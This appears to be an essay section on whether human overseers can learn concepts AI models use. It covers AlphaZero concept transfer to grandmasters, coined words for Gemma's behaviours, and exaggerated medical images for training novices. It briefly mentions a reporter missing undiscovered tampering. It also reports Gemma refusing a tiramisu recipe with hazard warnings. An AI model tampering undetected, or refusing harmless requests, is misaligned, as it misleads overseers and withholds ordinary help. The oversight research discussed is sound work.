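Sometimes the evidence arrives later. For example, a hospital eventually learns which patients had cancer, so it can train a reporter on scans that no doctor could have read correctly at the time. Training on these scans penalizes a reporter that only imitates a doctor looking at the scan, but not one that predicts what people will eventually find out. The second kind of reporter would still be wrong about tampering that nobody ever discovers.

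## Teaching people the concepts a model uses

If a model uses a concept that people lack, people might be able to learn it. Training overseers to do so would be the reverse of retraining models to match human judgements. The best evidence that it can work comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for concepts missing from human chess and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Kim would place such concepts in M but outside H.

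### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out possible continuations. From any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that a direction in the network's activations carries it. To find the direction, they looked for the list of numbers v that solves

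minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a rejected line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small tends to make most entries zero, so the concept involves only a few entries in the activation. For a concept to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. As written, the condition is satisfied when every entry of v is zero, so a working version must require a minimum difference between the two sides.

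Suppose each activation has three numbers and the minimum difference is 1. After one move, the preferred line gives (2, 5, 1) and the rejected line gives (2, 3, 1). After two moves, they give (3, 6, 1) and (3, 2, 2). The smallest solution is v = (0, 0.5, 0), which separates the lines by 1 after the first move and by 2 after the second. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall, and a computer can find it reliably.

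To avoid rediscovering basic ideas, the researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero from late in training disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker.

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. For the teachability filter, they collected more positions that met the same condition as each vector. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained it to copy the final version's moves in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the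 candidate vectors.

The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. In one late layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and positions from human games spanned 7,857. For each concept, the researchers tried to rebuild v from a fixed number of directions found in human games, then from the same number found in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the error using human games minus the error using AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the candidates left after the first filter. Only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

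This is a reasonable way to find ideas that people rarely play, but people may still know them. A grandmaster might avoid a sound plan because it is hard to carry out with little time on the clock. Schut and colleagues point out that human players also exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time, whereas AlphaZero was trained to play the best move.

### What the grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters had won a world championship title. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

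| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the players went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). The journal article gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, but the gain calculated from its own counts is 9.

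In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

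The evidence is thin. Each player was taught different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But if each concept counts as one observation, results this mixed cannot have a standard error below about 0.3, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors.

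The paper also doesn't describe a control group of players. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is less likely with grandmasters, who already search for unobvious ideas all the time. They could test this by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, as they did with the AI student. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. The study gives some reason to doubt the strongest version of premise 4, that people could never learn such concepts.

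Chess is a favourable case for teaching people a model's concepts, because the person and the model can both see the whole board. Whatever AlphaZero knows that a grandmaster doesn't is therefore a matter of concepts and calculation. People and AlphaZero also have a lot in common to start with, as *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network. This may not be true of every part of a chess program, however. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones.

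### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for the concepts that models use, much as chess players use "fork" and "pin" to avoid describing the same patterns repeatedly. A full account of a network's arithmetic is too detailed to be useful, and "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to predict a move. Words that stay in use tend to fall between these extremes. People can also combine words, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse", which would be difficult with paragraph-long descriptions.

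One objection is that new words are unnecessary because larger models will come to share human concepts anyway. Hewitt and colleagues reply that adversarial examples will probably persist and that people cannot reason about them. They also argue that the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as systems surpass people, since nobody knows how to do what only a machine can do. This second reply goes too far, because a system can outperform people by calculating faster with familiar concepts. Schut and colleagues list raw computing power as one possible source of superhuman ability.

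Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that stands for it. Everything else stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word. In one experiment, they trained a word on answers that Gemma, a language model from Google, had itself rated highly. Gemma then rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked to make them "extremely" this word, and 3.2 when asked to make them "extremely not" this word. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often the answers that Gemma rated lowest, which someone who had labelled the word "good" might not have guessed.

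### The word "lack"

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether a model could explain such a word in English. They trained one word for Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, on answers that were nearly always a single sentence. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, compared with 42.9 for Gemma's ordinary answers. The new word reduced Gemma's average to about two sentences, closing 98% of the gap.

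Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word, and one was "lack". To test it, they used a method they call plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word with the model's explanation and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. When they asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer length fell to 15.8 sentences, about 65% of the way to the length of the training answers. Its tiramisu recipe included the instructions "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also shortened the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model that had never encountered the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has a consistent effect on models.

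Plug-in evaluation is useful because an explanation can fail it. In a more systematic test of the word that produced single-sentence answers, Gemma's suggestion "statement" closed 86% of the gap, while "record" closed none of it. "Detailed", one of the synonyms for a word that produced long answers, made the answers slightly shorter.

People as well as models might understand "lack" as an instruction. The study reports no test of this, but someone asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing and keep it short. Google developed both models, so similar training could explain why the word worked on both. Testing the word on other companies' models would help settle this.

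People also chose most of the concepts in these experiments, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers. The results therefore show that a model can sometimes explain a word for a familiar concept, but not that a person can learn an unfamiliar one. The closest to an unfamiliar concept was a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. The model produced such an answer 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples, and 67% of the time when it contained the new word. People could use the word to get these answers without knowing what makes them probable to Gemini. An overseer who relied on a word like this would have little idea what else it changed.

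### Exaggerating a cue until people can see it

A new word doesn't help people much if they can't see what it refers to. Another approach is to alter pictures so that the cue the model uses stands out, have people learn from the altered pictures, and gradually return to ordinary ones.

Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, did this by turning an attacker's method around. Instead of changing a picture to make a network get it wrong, they look for the change δ that makes the right answer more obvious to the network, by maximising

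L_right(x + δ) − average of L_wrong(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ no larger than ε

Here x is the picture, each L is the network's raw score for a category, and ε limits the size of the change. The network needs adversarial training, because changes based on a standard network have little effect on people.

In their medical study, novices recruited online learned to sort close-up pictures of skin lesions into four categories, including melanoma and harmless moles. They practised on 128 pictures and saw the right answer after each one. For one group, the early pictures were exaggerated versions of ones the network judged easy. The exaggeration halved with each block of 16 pictures, and the last 32 were ordinary. Everyone then sorted 40 new, unaltered pictures without feedback.

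| Practice pictures | Correct on unaltered test pictures |
|---|---|
| Random and unaltered (control) | 38% |
| Exaggerated, with the exaggeration fading | 45% |
| Exaggerated, but in mixed order | 39% |
| Easier pictures first, unaltered | 44% |
| Easier pictures first, with fading exaggeration | 47% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The group with both aids also finished its practice faster, in an average of 10.5 minutes against 13.5 for the control group. Exaggeration helped only when it faded over time, and choosing easier pictures helped about as much. People given both aids were not significantly more accurate than those given exaggeration alone. In a separate task, telling benign from precancerous colon tissue, the combined method raised people's margin over guessing by about a third.

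These learners probably learned cues that people could already see, since the altered melanomas seemed to have more irregular borders and more colours, which doctors already look for. The method needs a network that relies on features people can see, so it is likely to work worst where the perceptual mismatch is greatest. If a pattern is too faint for the eye, someone might learn to recognise an exaggerated version and still see nothing in an ordinary photograph. That person would have to keep using the exaggerated pictures, much as biologists use an ultraviolet filter to see the markings on a flower, but this would be good enough for many overseers.

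Other researchers generate pictures from scratch. Dolezal, Wolk and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning generates synthetic cancer histology for explainability and education*, trained a generator to draw tumour tissue and turn it gradually from one type into another. They report that these pictures helped trainee pathologists classify a rare type of tumour. But the generator is a separate network from the classifier whose decisions it is meant to explain, and the two often disagree. For 64.1% of 1,000 generated pairs of breast tumour pictures, the classifier did not assign the pair to the intended types. Dolezal and colleagues used only pairs on which the networks agreed, which could leave out some of what the classifier relies on. Some pairs of lung pictures contained no tumour and differed in details such as an orange tint, which a trainee should not learn as a sign of cancer.

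Generated pictures can also be harder to read than real ones. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (Mohr, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 42 medical students and doctors diagnosed generated chest X-rays less accurately than real ones.

### How much overseers could learn, and from whom

Teaching every concept would take too long. Based on the figures for the largest Gemma 3 model, an overseer might face more than 8,000 unexplained neurons for a single token. Learning them at ten minutes each would take over 1,300 hours, or about 33 working weeks. That estimate is optimistic, since people were still wrong more than half the time after ten minutes of practice with four kinds of skin lesion. An overseer could study only the concepts behind dangerous behaviour, but would first need some other way to find them.

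Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they expected the new concepts to lie just beyond what those players already knew. They suggest other people might need a different kind of teaching. If a model were used in a field that nobody understood well, there might be no experts comparable to grandmasters who could be taught its concepts.

People who learn from a model can also learn its mistakes. The grandmasters' answers were marked against AlphaZero's moves, which is reasonable because its results show that it plays better than they do. The skin-lesion study used diagnoses that did not come from the network, but Talbot and colleagues still warn that most of the pictures show pale skin. Exaggerating the features the network associates with melanoma could therefore teach people to miss it on darker skin. The method also tended to turn harmless moles into smooth, uniform blobs, hiding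 how varied real moles are. An overseer learning a model's concept of a "safe plan" might have only the model's own judgments to learn from, and with enough practice could become worse at noticing when those judgments were wrong.

Finally, a person may learn a concept that the model does not use. Even after study, the grandmasters disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the puzzles. Schut and colleagues find it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Neither of their filters tests whether removing a concept vector from AlphaZero changes its choice of move, so a player could learn something true about chess that does not affect AlphaZero's decision.

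Plug-in evaluation does not rule out a mismatch either. For the word that produced wrong answers, Gemini compiled Gemma's replies into a longer explanation. This explanation closed 127% of the gap, so it had a stronger effect than the training answers. But its instructions included replying with random words or strings of characters, and such replies would count as wrong whether or not the explanation matched what the new word meant to Gemma.

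The researchers could make the chess test stricter by adding positions that look suitable for a concept but in which AlphaZero chooses an ordinary move. A player who had learned only to prefer strange moves would get those wrong.
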